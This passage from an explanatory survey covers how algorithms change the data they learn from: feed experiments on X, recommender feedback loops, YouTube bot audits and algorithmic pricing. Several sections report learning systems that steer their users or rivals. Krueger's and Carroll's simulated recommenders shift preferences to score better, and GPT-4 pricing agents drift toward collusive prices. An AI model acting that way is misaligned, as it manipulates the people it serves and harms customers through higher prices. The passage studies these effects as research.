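Both extension studies tested rankings that researchers had designed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X was using in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

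This design contains two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of switching it off for people who had used the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 (significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
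| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes, higher meaning more conservative | +0.12 (significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

The effects are in standard deviations and compare people assigned to switch with people assigned to stay, whether or not they complied. An effect of 0.12 would move someone in the middle of the attitude index to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm on also raised the share of people who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from 19.6 to 25.2 per cent.

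One significant and one non-significant result do not prove that two effects differ. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, and both groups responded alike, the two effects would add up to zero. On the attitude index they add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05 implied by the published figures, so a sum this far from zero would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so those accounts' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

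People had chosen their original feeds, which weakens the comparison between switching on and switching off. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree. The difference in effects remained after the researchers weighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much control people wanted over what they read.

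Gauthier and colleagues avoid this problem in a different comparison, limited to people who had started on the chronological feed. Some were randomly assigned to use the algorithm for seven weeks, while the rest stayed chronological. The study then examined the chronological feeds that both groups saw or would have seen at the end. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm, with an interval from 2.6 to 15.5. This estimate comes from the small number of participants who ran a browser extension.

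### Why the same feed can produce different data

When we use the distribution map D(θ), we assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data. In that last comparison, the same chronological rule produced different feeds for two groups because one had used the algorithm first. If θ is the chronological rule, D(θ) would have to be two different distributions, one for each history.

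The definition of sensitivity then fails because no value of ε satisfies its inequality. The two deployments have identical parameters, so ε times the distance between their parameters is zero, but their data differ.

Models that let new data depend on the previous data as well as on θ can represent lasting changes in which accounts people follow. If s is the list of accounts a person follows, we can write the distribution as D(θ, s). The algorithm changes s, and the new s persists after the operator restores the old θ. Because the effect of a change in θ now depends on s, an auditor has to report which accounts people followed at the start and, separately, how much of the effect remains after the operator reverses the change.

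Performative power can accommodate the difference because it is defined relative to the current situation. This also means its value depends on which feed people already use. Suppose X had moved everyone in the sample to the algorithmic feed. About 24 per cent would have switched, so the average shift on the attitude index over the whole sample would have been 0.24 × 0.12, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Moving everyone to the chronological feed would have shifted the average by about 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. If everyone had already been using the algorithmic feed, assigning everyone to it would have changed nothing, even if it had shifted their attitudes years earlier.

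An auditor who only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss its past influence. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effects on Meta's platforms. The explanation is plausible for policy attitudes but weaker for affective polarisation, which did not change on X even when the algorithm was switched on.

The results also may not describe X today. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report that in 2025 X built its language model Grok into the ranking, labelling and moderation of posts.

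### Separate bounds for exposure and attitudes

Each experiment gives a lower bound on performative power for the people and outcomes it studied, provided that the action set includes the tested feed and there is no interference between participants.

| Platform | Action | Outcome | Lower bound from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Chronological feed replaces algorithm | Share of content from like-minded sources | 5.6 points |
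| Facebook | Chronological feed replaces algorithm | Affective polarisation | None above zero |
| X | Algorithm replaces chronological feed | Share of posts from news organisations | 15.5 points |
| X | Algorithm replaces chronological feed | Index of policy and news attitudes | 0.12 standard deviations |
| X | Algorithm replaces chronological feed | Affective polarisation | None above zero |
| X | Extension adds hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | 2.5 degrees |
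| Facebook, Reddit and X | Extension applies one of five new rankings | Gap in warmth between the parties | 1.5 degrees |

X scores high on exposure and low on attitudes. News organisations supplied about 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, while attitudes moved by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The high exposure score is unsurprising, since an operator decides what its own feed contains. Reporting that score as X's power over people, or averaging it with the attitude score, would be misleading.

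The rows for X also show why the action set matters. Switching between X's own two feeds had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, but the researchers' rankings changed how warmly people felt towards the other party. X could apply such rankings itself, so it has some power over that outcome.

The estimates are noisy, so a cautious auditor would use the lower ends of their intervals. That reduces the bound on attitudes from 0.12 to 0.04 standard deviations, and the bound on warmth from 2.5 to about 0.2 degrees. Choosing the largest of several noisy estimates would exaggerate the bound. Averaging over the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested avoids this, because the strongest of the five must have at least the average effect.

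An operator may still be able to change polarisation even if no measured effect is above zero, because an untested action might have an effect or opposite changes might have cancelled out.

### Friends and creators

All these experiments assigned individuals to feeds, while the people around them mostly kept their usual ones. Iyer notes that participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. If the algorithm makes those friends angrier, their angry posts reach people in both groups, so comparing the groups cannot reveal this effect.

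Suppose a new ranking lowers a person's polarisation by 1 degree through their own feed, and by 2 more degrees if all their friends also have it. In a small trial, people in the treatment and control groups have equally few friends with the new ranking, so the measured effect is 1 degree. Deploying the ranking to everyone would lower polarisation by 3 degrees.

People who post for large audiences may also respond to the ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages, so posters learn what will spread and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Milli and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the Meta experiment in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The experiment could not measure whether algorithms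 affect attitudes by changing what users produce.

The Meta experiment was far too small to give page owners a reason to post differently. Facebook had about 231 million adult US accounts in 2020, according to UTS, so a page with a million US followers would have had about 100 followers among the 23,000 participants.

Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopts them for everyone, because users who are less polarised share posts that are less polarising, and creators would have a reason to be constructive. Their experiment did not test this. Creators might instead learn to make divisive posts that the classifier scores as constructive.

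### Randomising groups and waiting longer

A cluster-randomised experiment, which gives everyone in a group the same feed ranking, can measure some of the influence of friends if the members of each group interact mostly with one another, as in a town or a circle of friends. Suppose that in the example above, 80 per cent of each person's friends are in the same group and the rest are spread evenly over treated and untreated groups. Then 90 per cent of a treated person's friends have the new ranking, compared with 10 per cent of an untreated person's. The experiment would measure a fall of 1 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.6 degrees, which is closer to the true 3 than the individual trial's 1.

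The operator could estimate the two parts separately by varying the share of people treated in each group. Some groups might have a quarter of their members on the new feed and others three-quarters. Comparing untreated people across these groups would show how much other people's feeds affect them.

The loss of precision can be severe, because people in the same group tend to be alike. Compared with an individual trial of the same size, groups of m people multiply the variance of the estimate by about

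1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. With 1,000 people per group and a ρ of only 0.01, this factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations with 80 per cent power takes about 17,400 people in each arm of an individual trial, without adjusting for people's earlier answers. In these groups it would take about 192,000. Few outside researchers could recruit so many people, so in practice the operator would have to run the experiment.

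Clustering reveals little about how creators respond. A politician or a national newspaper posts to every town at once and has no reason to post differently unless much of the audience gets the new feed. Randomising whole countries or language communities would reveal more, but there are few of them and they differ in many other ways.

Long-term holdouts measure effects that build up slowly. An operator keeps a small, randomly chosen share of users on an old version of the system for a year or more while everyone else receives the updates. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of the updates on users' own feeds. At the end, the operator can give both groups the same feed for a while. Any difference that remains must come from their different histories, as with the chronological feeds on X.

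When a platform withholds feed algorithm updates from a holdout group for a long period, some users leave during the experiment. If the updates influence who leaves, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. The holdout group also sees posts by creators who have adapted to the new algorithm, so the comparison misses changes in what people post. An operator could reduce that problem by holding out whole countries for several years, but would then have very few groups to compare.

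## Simulations and usage records of recommender feedback

A video site or news app recommends items, records which ones people click, retrains its model on those records and recommends again. Randomised experiments on feeds give some people a different ranking for a few weeks, so they cannot show what happens when a whole site repeats this loop many times. Researchers have mostly studied repeated retraining in simulations, which they can partly check against automated accounts, viewing experiments and usage records.

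### How an early lead becomes an apparent preference

Suppose a news app has two articles, A and B, and shows one of them to each of its 1,000 daily visitors. Visitors like the articles equally, and half click on whichever one they see. On the first day, the app happens to show A to 550 people and B to 450, so A gets 275 clicks and B gets 225.

That night the operator retrains the recommender on the day's clicks. The recommender sets the ratio of A's displays to B's to the square of the ratio of their clicks, which favours the item with more clicks. A had 1.22 times as many clicks as B, so the next day the app shows A 1.49 times as often as B. The operator repeats this every night.

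| Day | Shown A | Shown B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 450 | 275 | 225 |
| 2 | 599 | 401 | 300 | 200 |
| 3 | 691 | 309 | 345 | 155 |
| 4 | 833 | 167 | 416 | 84 |
| 5 | 961 | 39 | 481 | 19 |

By the fifth day, A gets about 25 times as many clicks as B. An analyst who saw only the clicks would conclude that people greatly preferred A, although their tastes never changed. The number of clicks per display gives the right answer, 50 per cent for both articles, but an operator can calculate it only if it records what it showed. On a page with several items, the analyst would also have to allow for their positions.

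The lead grows because the recommender gives the leading article a larger share of displays than its share of clicks. If the app showed the articles in proportion to their clicks, the loop would keep the accidental lead at about 55 to 45, apart from chance variation.

### A simulation with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a larger version of this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Each community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. Each user placed a fixed value on every item and could judge that value almost perfectly in advance. At each step, each user had to choose one item they had not chosen before.

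Position in the list also affected the choice. The simulation multiplied the value of the item in place n by n^−0.8, and the user took the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place therefore had to be worth more than six times as much to the user as the top item to be chosen over it.

The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one that ranked items by their true value to each user. To measure how alike two users' choices were, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two people choose ten items each and have five in common, the result is 5/15, or a third.

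When the simulated operator trained its recommender only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and the difference then faded. When it retrained at every step, similar users' choices became more alike under all four recommenders than under the ideal one, and the difference kept growing. The users whose choices had converged most also tended to get the least value from what they chose.

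The simulation by Chaney and colleagues shows that repeated retraining can make people behave more alike even if their tastes stay the same. It can't show that recommenders make tastes more alike, because it assumes fixed tastes. The simulated users also had to choose something at every step, whereas a real person can close the app when the recommendations are poor. The researchers report that the results held for other position weights.

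Matrix factorisation infers hidden traits of users and items from past choices, while content filtering matches users to labelled attributes of items. The two methods made users about equally similar to one another, but matrix factorisation concentrated choices on fewer items. A measure of user similarity alone would not capture this difference.

The loop also biases tests of new recommenders on old records. In the two-article example, a model that always predicted a click on A would be right for about 96 per cent of the clicks on day five. Chaney and colleagues warn that researchers often test recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens, a site that recommends films based on similar users' ratings. Methods that work the same way will probably do well on those data.

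### Simulations in which interests change

If recommendations can change what people like, a recommender may score better by making people easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead a recommender to do this.

In the simplest test, a model forecasts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the model's forecast of the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number and removes the error on the first number at the next step. Over time, this reduces the total error if the variance of the first number is more than 0.25.

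Ordinary training, which adjusts the model to reduce its current error, produced forecasts near zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A model that forecasts above 0.5 has smaller errors afterwards, so the procedure is more likely to copy it. With large populations, the surviving models often forecast above 0.5, even though the definition of error was the same. Product tests on users can likewise select models that steer users.

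Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing a user an article always increased that user's interest in its topic, so interests were bound to drift under any recommender. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and interests drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, though, it caused extra drift only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. The researchers tried moving the models between copies of the site so that no model would benefit from changes it had caused. This had largely worked in the simple tests, but it failed on the news site.

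*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximised engagement at the next step with one that maximised it over a longer sequence. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommendations to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage.

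The researchers used three sets of preferences to score the items that users chose: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender to do well on all three scores.

| Preferences used for scoring | Next-step recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term, trained on all three scores |
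|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

An operator that measured only current engagement would choose the ordinary long-term recommender. The items it led users to choose had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation so that manipulating preferences would be rewarded, so the scores don't indicate how much real recommenders shift preferences.

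Their attempt to predict such shifts before deployment is more relevant to an audit. They trained a model of users only on the lists shown and the choices made, then used it to train and score new recommenders. The user model correctly ranked the recommender trained only for engagement below the one trained on all three scores, but it gave the engagement-only recommender a total score of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The researchers could discover this error because they knew the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people.

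### Automated accounts on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested a real recommender with bots (automated accounts). From a panel of 87,988 US desktop users, they selected 125 viewing histories, most of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. Of the other three, one always took the top sidebar recommendation, one took a random sidebar recommendation each time, and one took a random recommendation from the home page each time.

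On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels. It widened by 0.002 to 0.003 for each extra far-right video among the first 60, on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty more would widen it by roughly one standard deviation.

In a second experiment, bots watched the videos in a far-right viewer's history and then switched to those in a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos from the first history. The home page changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. In the two-article example, the lead never fades because visitors can click only on what the app shows them, whereas the bots could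 watch other videos and YouTube's recommendations adjusted in response.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender moderates what people watch, if it has any effect, but that conclusion depends on the comparison used. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random will watch a far-right video one time in ten, but a person who wants far-right videos can find one in the sidebar every time. The bot's viewing would be more moderate than the person's even if recommendations had supplied every video the person watched. The viewing histories also came from a site that was already making recommendations, so they do not show what people would have watched without recommendations.

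The study is still good evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing typical accounts towards more partisan videos than their owners already chose. It applies to early 2023, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of harmful content. The bots also watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and because bots have no opinions, the study could not measure whether the videos change people's views.

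Other bot studies seem to contradict this one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, describe an audit in which Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. Both findings could be correct if the recommendations to a right-wing account are more partisan than those to other accounts but less partisan than the videos its owner would pick.

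### People on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people to see whether recommendations changed their opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and used YouTube's own videos and recommendations. In three of the experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four recommendations at a time. Three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version.

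The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they spent on the site. The researchers found no substantial effect on policy views, trust in the news media or hostility towards the other party. A fourth experiment, which compared sequences of videos that grew more extreme with sequences that stayed constant, also found little change in attitudes. The choice of first video did influence political moderates, so the surveys could detect some persuasion.

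The two versions may have differed too little to produce a large effect. In four random choices, a viewer would pick about 2.5 videos on the first video's side from the slanted lists, compared with 2 from the balanced lists. The difference is small because a viewer who switches sides then gets recommendations slanted toward the new side. A viewer determined to watch only one side could do so in either version. Each session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects of longer exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group.

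These results conflict with the simulations in one respect. Krueger and colleagues assumed that every article a user saw would increase interest in its topic, and Carroll and colleagues assumed that preferences would adapt to the recommendations. In the experiments with real people, recommendations changed viewing but not opinions, at least in the short term. However, someone can become more interested in videos about guns without changing their mind about gun control, so the conflict would be clearer if the experiments had measured interest some weeks later.

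The evidence on popular items also partly conflicts. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, retraining amplified the recommenders' effects on how unevenly people's choices were spread across items. On YouTube, the bots that followed recommendations did not consistently watch more popular or less popular videos than the bots that copied people. This is weak evidence against concentration on the real site, because a test with a few bots cannot measure what happens when the recommender is retrained on millions of people's clicks.

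### Users who train their feeds

The simulated users chose items for their immediate value. Real users may also click to influence what they see next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions, so nothing they did affected which songs came next.

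Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm gave more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it gave more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second group 6.4. Separately, the researchers had promised half of all participants personalised recommendations at the end. This half liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

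Some participants may have pressed "like" just because the researchers had mentioned it. That would not explain why people who heard about listening time used the buttons less than people who heard nothing, since neither group's instructions mentioned the buttons. The promise of recommendations also did not tell people what to press.

It is less certain how common this behaviour is outside the laboratory. Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they tried to influence the algorithms they normally used, and used ChatGPT to classify the written answers. On average over ten runs, it classified 47 per cent of participants as doing so, but the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

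In the experiment, the data changed when only the description of the algorithm changed. The distribution map does not account for what users believe about a model. If likes increase after an update, users may be enjoying the new recommendations more or trying harder to correct them.

Platforms have begun to let people give instructions directly. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Facebook introduced controls in October 2026 that accept requests in users' own words. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, points out that a person may finish a video because it is enjoyable or frightening, or to check whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. Written requests could help. But Meta combines them with its existing signals, so Trattner proposes testing whether a topic returns after a user excludes it.

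### Estimating steerability from usage records

Counting clicks on recommendations probably overstates a recommender's influence. Someone who is shopping for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, for example, might have searched for a hat anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) reports that such counts attributed roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity to recommenders.

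Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, show when an auditor can do better using records of both recommendations and consumption. They define steerability as the change in average consumption that results from replacing one platform action with another. Their model is

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

Here x_t is what a person consumes in week t, u_t is what the platform recommends, and ξ_t is an outside shock, such as a news event. The function f represents habit, and g represents the effect of recommendations. The functions h and r describe how the platform chooses what to recommend. The steerability between actions u and u′ is g(u′) − g(u).

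If recommendations depended only on current viewing, the auditor could not separate their effect from that of habit. Cheng and colleagues separate the two by using the platform's memory of its earlier recommendations.

Suppose that each week a platform recommends two cryptocurrency videos for every hour of them a person watched that week, plus half the number it recommended the week before. It recommended none before the first week.

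1. In week 1, a jump in the price of Bitcoin leads Ana to watch six hours, while Ben watches two. The platform recommends 12 videos to Ana and 4 to Ben.
2. In week 2, unrelated events lead both to watch four hours. The platform now recommends 14 videos to Ana (8 + 6) and 10 to Ben (8 + 2).
3. In week 3, people like Ana watch an average of 0.4 hours more than people like Ben. Their viewing in week 2 was equal, so the four extra recommendations caused the difference, at 0.1 hours each.

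The method needs both shocks because the first gives people different recommendation histories and the second brings people with different histories to the same level of viewing. Cheng and colleagues proved that two successive shocks are enough in their general model and that fewer may not be. One shock can be enough if all the relationships are linear and the auditor has longer records. The platform does not have to randomise anything, but its recommendations must respond to viewing strongly enough for the shocks to produce every action the auditor wants to compare.

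The method fails if the platform doesn't use data on what people watch or has no memory of what it recommended. It can also give the wrong answer if a shock lasts. If Bitcoin were still in the news in week 3, people like Ana might watch more for that reason, and the auditor would wrongly credit the recommendations. The same error arises if older habits or some unrecorded influence affects both the recommendations and later viewing.

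An auditor can adjust for a longer history, but then fewer people have comparable histories. Cheng and colleagues showed this with US avocado sales, treating the price as the platform's action and purchases as consumption. When they adjusted for one past period, they found both high and low prices after every kind of sales history. When they adjusted for nine, the data contained no high price after 73 of the 145 histories. They did not test the method on records from a recommender, so it is unknown how often real feeds meet its conditions.

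### When creators respond

Recommendations can also change which items exist. Suppose a different writer produces each article in the two-article example, and the app pays by the click. By the fifth day, B's writer receives 4 per cent of the money and may start writing articles like A. If that happened, the operator would have no articles like B to show, even after returning to showing the two kinds equally. The operator could not detect the loss from clicks per display, which measure only the articles that remain.

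None of the simulations, bot studies or viewing experiments described here measured how creators altered their work after a change in ranking. Cen and colleagues cite several studies of creators adapting the type and frequency of their posts to platforms. Chaney and colleagues suggest that recommenders may change what companies such as Netflix produce, because these companies use viewing data to decide what to make. Their simulation did not include producers.

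The closest measured case is the increase in Reddit comments that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Google's AI Overviews. The increase may be due only to more visitors, and a count of comments does not show whether people wrote differently.

If a platform introduced a new ranking in some languages before others, researchers could compare how creators' posts changed in each language. They would need to include creators who started or stopped posting, since a ranking can change the supply of videos or articles even if no individual creator changes style.

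## Natural experiments and simulations in algorithmic pricing

A seller's sales records depend on the prices it charged, just as a recommender's records depend on what it displayed. A seller that uses its sales records to set new prices can therefore misjudge demand even if customers' tastes never change. Its prices may also lead other sellers to change theirs. Researchers studying a pricing algorithm have to work out whether customers, rivals or the algorithm's own users changed their behaviour.

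### How cheap seats hide demand for expensive ones

Airlines sell similar seats at several fares and hold some back for travellers who will pay the high fare. The number held back is the protection level. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed an airline that sets this level from past high-fare sales but overlooks that people who would pay the high fare buy a cheap ticket when they can get one.

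In a simple example, a plane has 100 seats and 120 people want to fly. Half would pay £300 and the other half only £100. They arrive in random order, and everyone buys a £100 ticket while they last. The airline starts by protecting 60 seats for the £300 fare, one for each person willing to pay it. The first 40 arrivals buy the cheap tickets. Half of the remaining 80 people will pay £300, so the airline sells 40 expensive tickets and flies with 20 empty seats. It concludes that 40 people want the high fare and protects 40 seats on the next flight.

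| Flight | Seats protected | £100 tickets sold | £300 tickets sold (average) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | £16,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 30 | £15,000 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 25 | £14,500 |
| 4 | 25 | 75 | 22.5 | £14,250 |
| Eventually | 20 | 80 | 20 | £14,000 |

Cooper and colleagues call this the spiral-down effect. In the example, each seat removed from protection cuts high-fare sales by half a seat, so the sensitivity is 0.5 and retraining converges. The airline ends up forecasting 20 high-fare sales and making 20, so its forecast is exactly right and its model is performatively stable. But 60 people on every flight would have paid £300, so an airline that never offered the cheap fare would have earned £18,000 per flight.

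Only customers respond, by changing which ticket they buy, while their willingness to pay stays the same. The analysis explains the mechanism but doesn't estimate how much revenue real airlines lose to it. One remedy is to record which fares were on sale at each purchase and forecast high-fare demand separately for periods when the cheap fare was closed.

### Price experiments that move in step

A seller can also vary its price deliberately to learn how customers respond, but the results will mislead it if a competitor's price moves at the same time. Take two shops whose goods cost nothing to supply. If the first charges p₁ and the second p₂, the first shop sells

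q₁ = 100 − 2p₁ + p₂

and the second shop's sales follow the same pattern. If the first shop alone raises its price by £1, it loses two sales. If both shops raise their prices by £1, it loses only one, because fewer customers gain by switching. An algorithm that records only its own price and sales would conclude that customers are less sensitive to price than they are.

Let ρ be the correlation between the two shops' price changes, and let the changes be equally large on average. The first shop's algorithm then estimates that each extra £1 costs it b = 2 − ρ sales. It stops raising its price when q₁ = bp₁, the point at which it believes revenue is highest. When both shops charge the same price p, each sells 100 − p, so they settle at

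p = 100/(3 − ρ)

If the two shops' price changes are unrelated, the price is about £33, the ordinary competitive price in this market. It is £40 at a correlation of 0.5, and £50 if the prices move exactly together, which is what a single owner of both shops would charge.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found in simulations that the prices set by independent algorithms can move together even when the algorithms don't communicate or take account of each other's prices. When sales data contained little random noise, the algorithms' price experiments became correlated and prices rose above the competitive level, whereas with noisy data prices ended up near that level. Each algorithm underestimated how sensitive its customers were to its own price because it did not account for the effect of rivals' price changes on its sales.

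### Algorithms that punish price cuts

Other algorithms track their rivals' prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each algorithm kept a score for every price it could charge after each combination of recent prices. It usually chose the price with the highest score, occasionally tried another, and updated the scores based on the profits that followed.

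The algorithms typically earned profits 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint-monopoly level. To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in response, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. The algorithms had learned to make undercutting unprofitable, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

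The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its price ten times a day would need about 137 years to complete 500,000 rounds, although a company could train an algorithm in simulation first. The outcome also depends on which algorithms are used. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, note that some combinations make markets more competitive and that theorists have not agreed on which result to expect.

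Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices, giving them past prices and profits and instructions to maximise long-run profit. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed protecting profit than when they also mentioned that lower prices bring more sales. A company could therefore unintentionally affect its rivals' prices by rewording a prompt. Customers in all these simulations follow a fixed demand formula, so only the sellers' behaviour changes.

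### German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to report their prices, which gives researchers and pricing software a detailed price record for every station. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data to study what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. For each station they looked for the week of the sharpest change in each of four measures:

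- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes;
- how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices;
- how strongly its prices responded to local weather.

They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017, when software companies were advertising the new tools.

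Stations that chose to adopt the software may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their profits. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, a source of variation in adoption that should affect a station's margin only through adoption. For example, a station might adopt because its brand's headquarters had subsidised the software. According to Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, the estimated increase in margins using this method was roughly 15 per cent.

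Margins rose only at stations with competitors. If the software had raised margins simply by forecasting demand better, stations with a local monopoly should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did.

In markets where every station adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Quick matching discourages cuts. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €10 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents and takes 60 litres an hour of the other's sales, it earns €12.80 an hour until the other matches the cut, and €8 an hour afterwards. If the lower price lasts ten hours, the station that cut first earns €4 more than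 it would have at the original price when the match takes five hours, but about €15 less when it takes one.

This is good evidence that adoption changed how rivals competed, but it is less certain that the algorithm alone was responsible. The instrument accounts for a station's own reasons for adopting, but not its brand's. If a brand introduced the software together with a new loyalty card, the estimate would include the effect of both. The classification would also miss a station that adopted the software without changing its pricing much, and could count as an adopter one that only hired a more active manager.

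In a market with two stations, a test of one firm's influence that gave the software only to that firm's station would show no increase in margins. The large increase appears only when both stations have it.

### Airbnb's pricing tool

Pricing software can also lower prices. In 2015 Airbnb gave its hosts a tool that could set their nightly rates automatically. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, compared hosts who turned it on with hosts who did not, before and after its introduction. Among adopters, the average nightly rate fell by 5.7 per cent and daily revenue rose by 8.6 per cent. Those figures imply about 15 per cent more nights booked, so both hosts and guests changed their behaviour.

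Before the pricing tool became available, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties. The gap was 71.3 per cent smaller among hosts who adopted it. But Black hosts were less likely to adopt it, and the gap widened across all hosts. An estimate from adopters alone would have had the wrong sign for the whole population.

Because hosts chose whether to use the tool, the study measures the effect of adoption on those who wanted it. Hosts who expected little benefit might have gained less. Interference between hosts can also exaggerate the effect. If an adopter takes a booking that would have gone to a neighbour who did not adopt, the comparison shows a difference of two bookings, although the adopter gained only one and the total did not change.

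### Rents and pricing software

American landlords increasingly set rents with software that recommends a price for each flat. For most of the period from 2005 to 2017, two products dominated the market: YieldStar, owned by the property-software company RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) matched adoption dates from old industry surveys, press releases and similar sources to annual rents and occupancy in 37,216 buildings. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings, containing a third of the flats, used pricing software.

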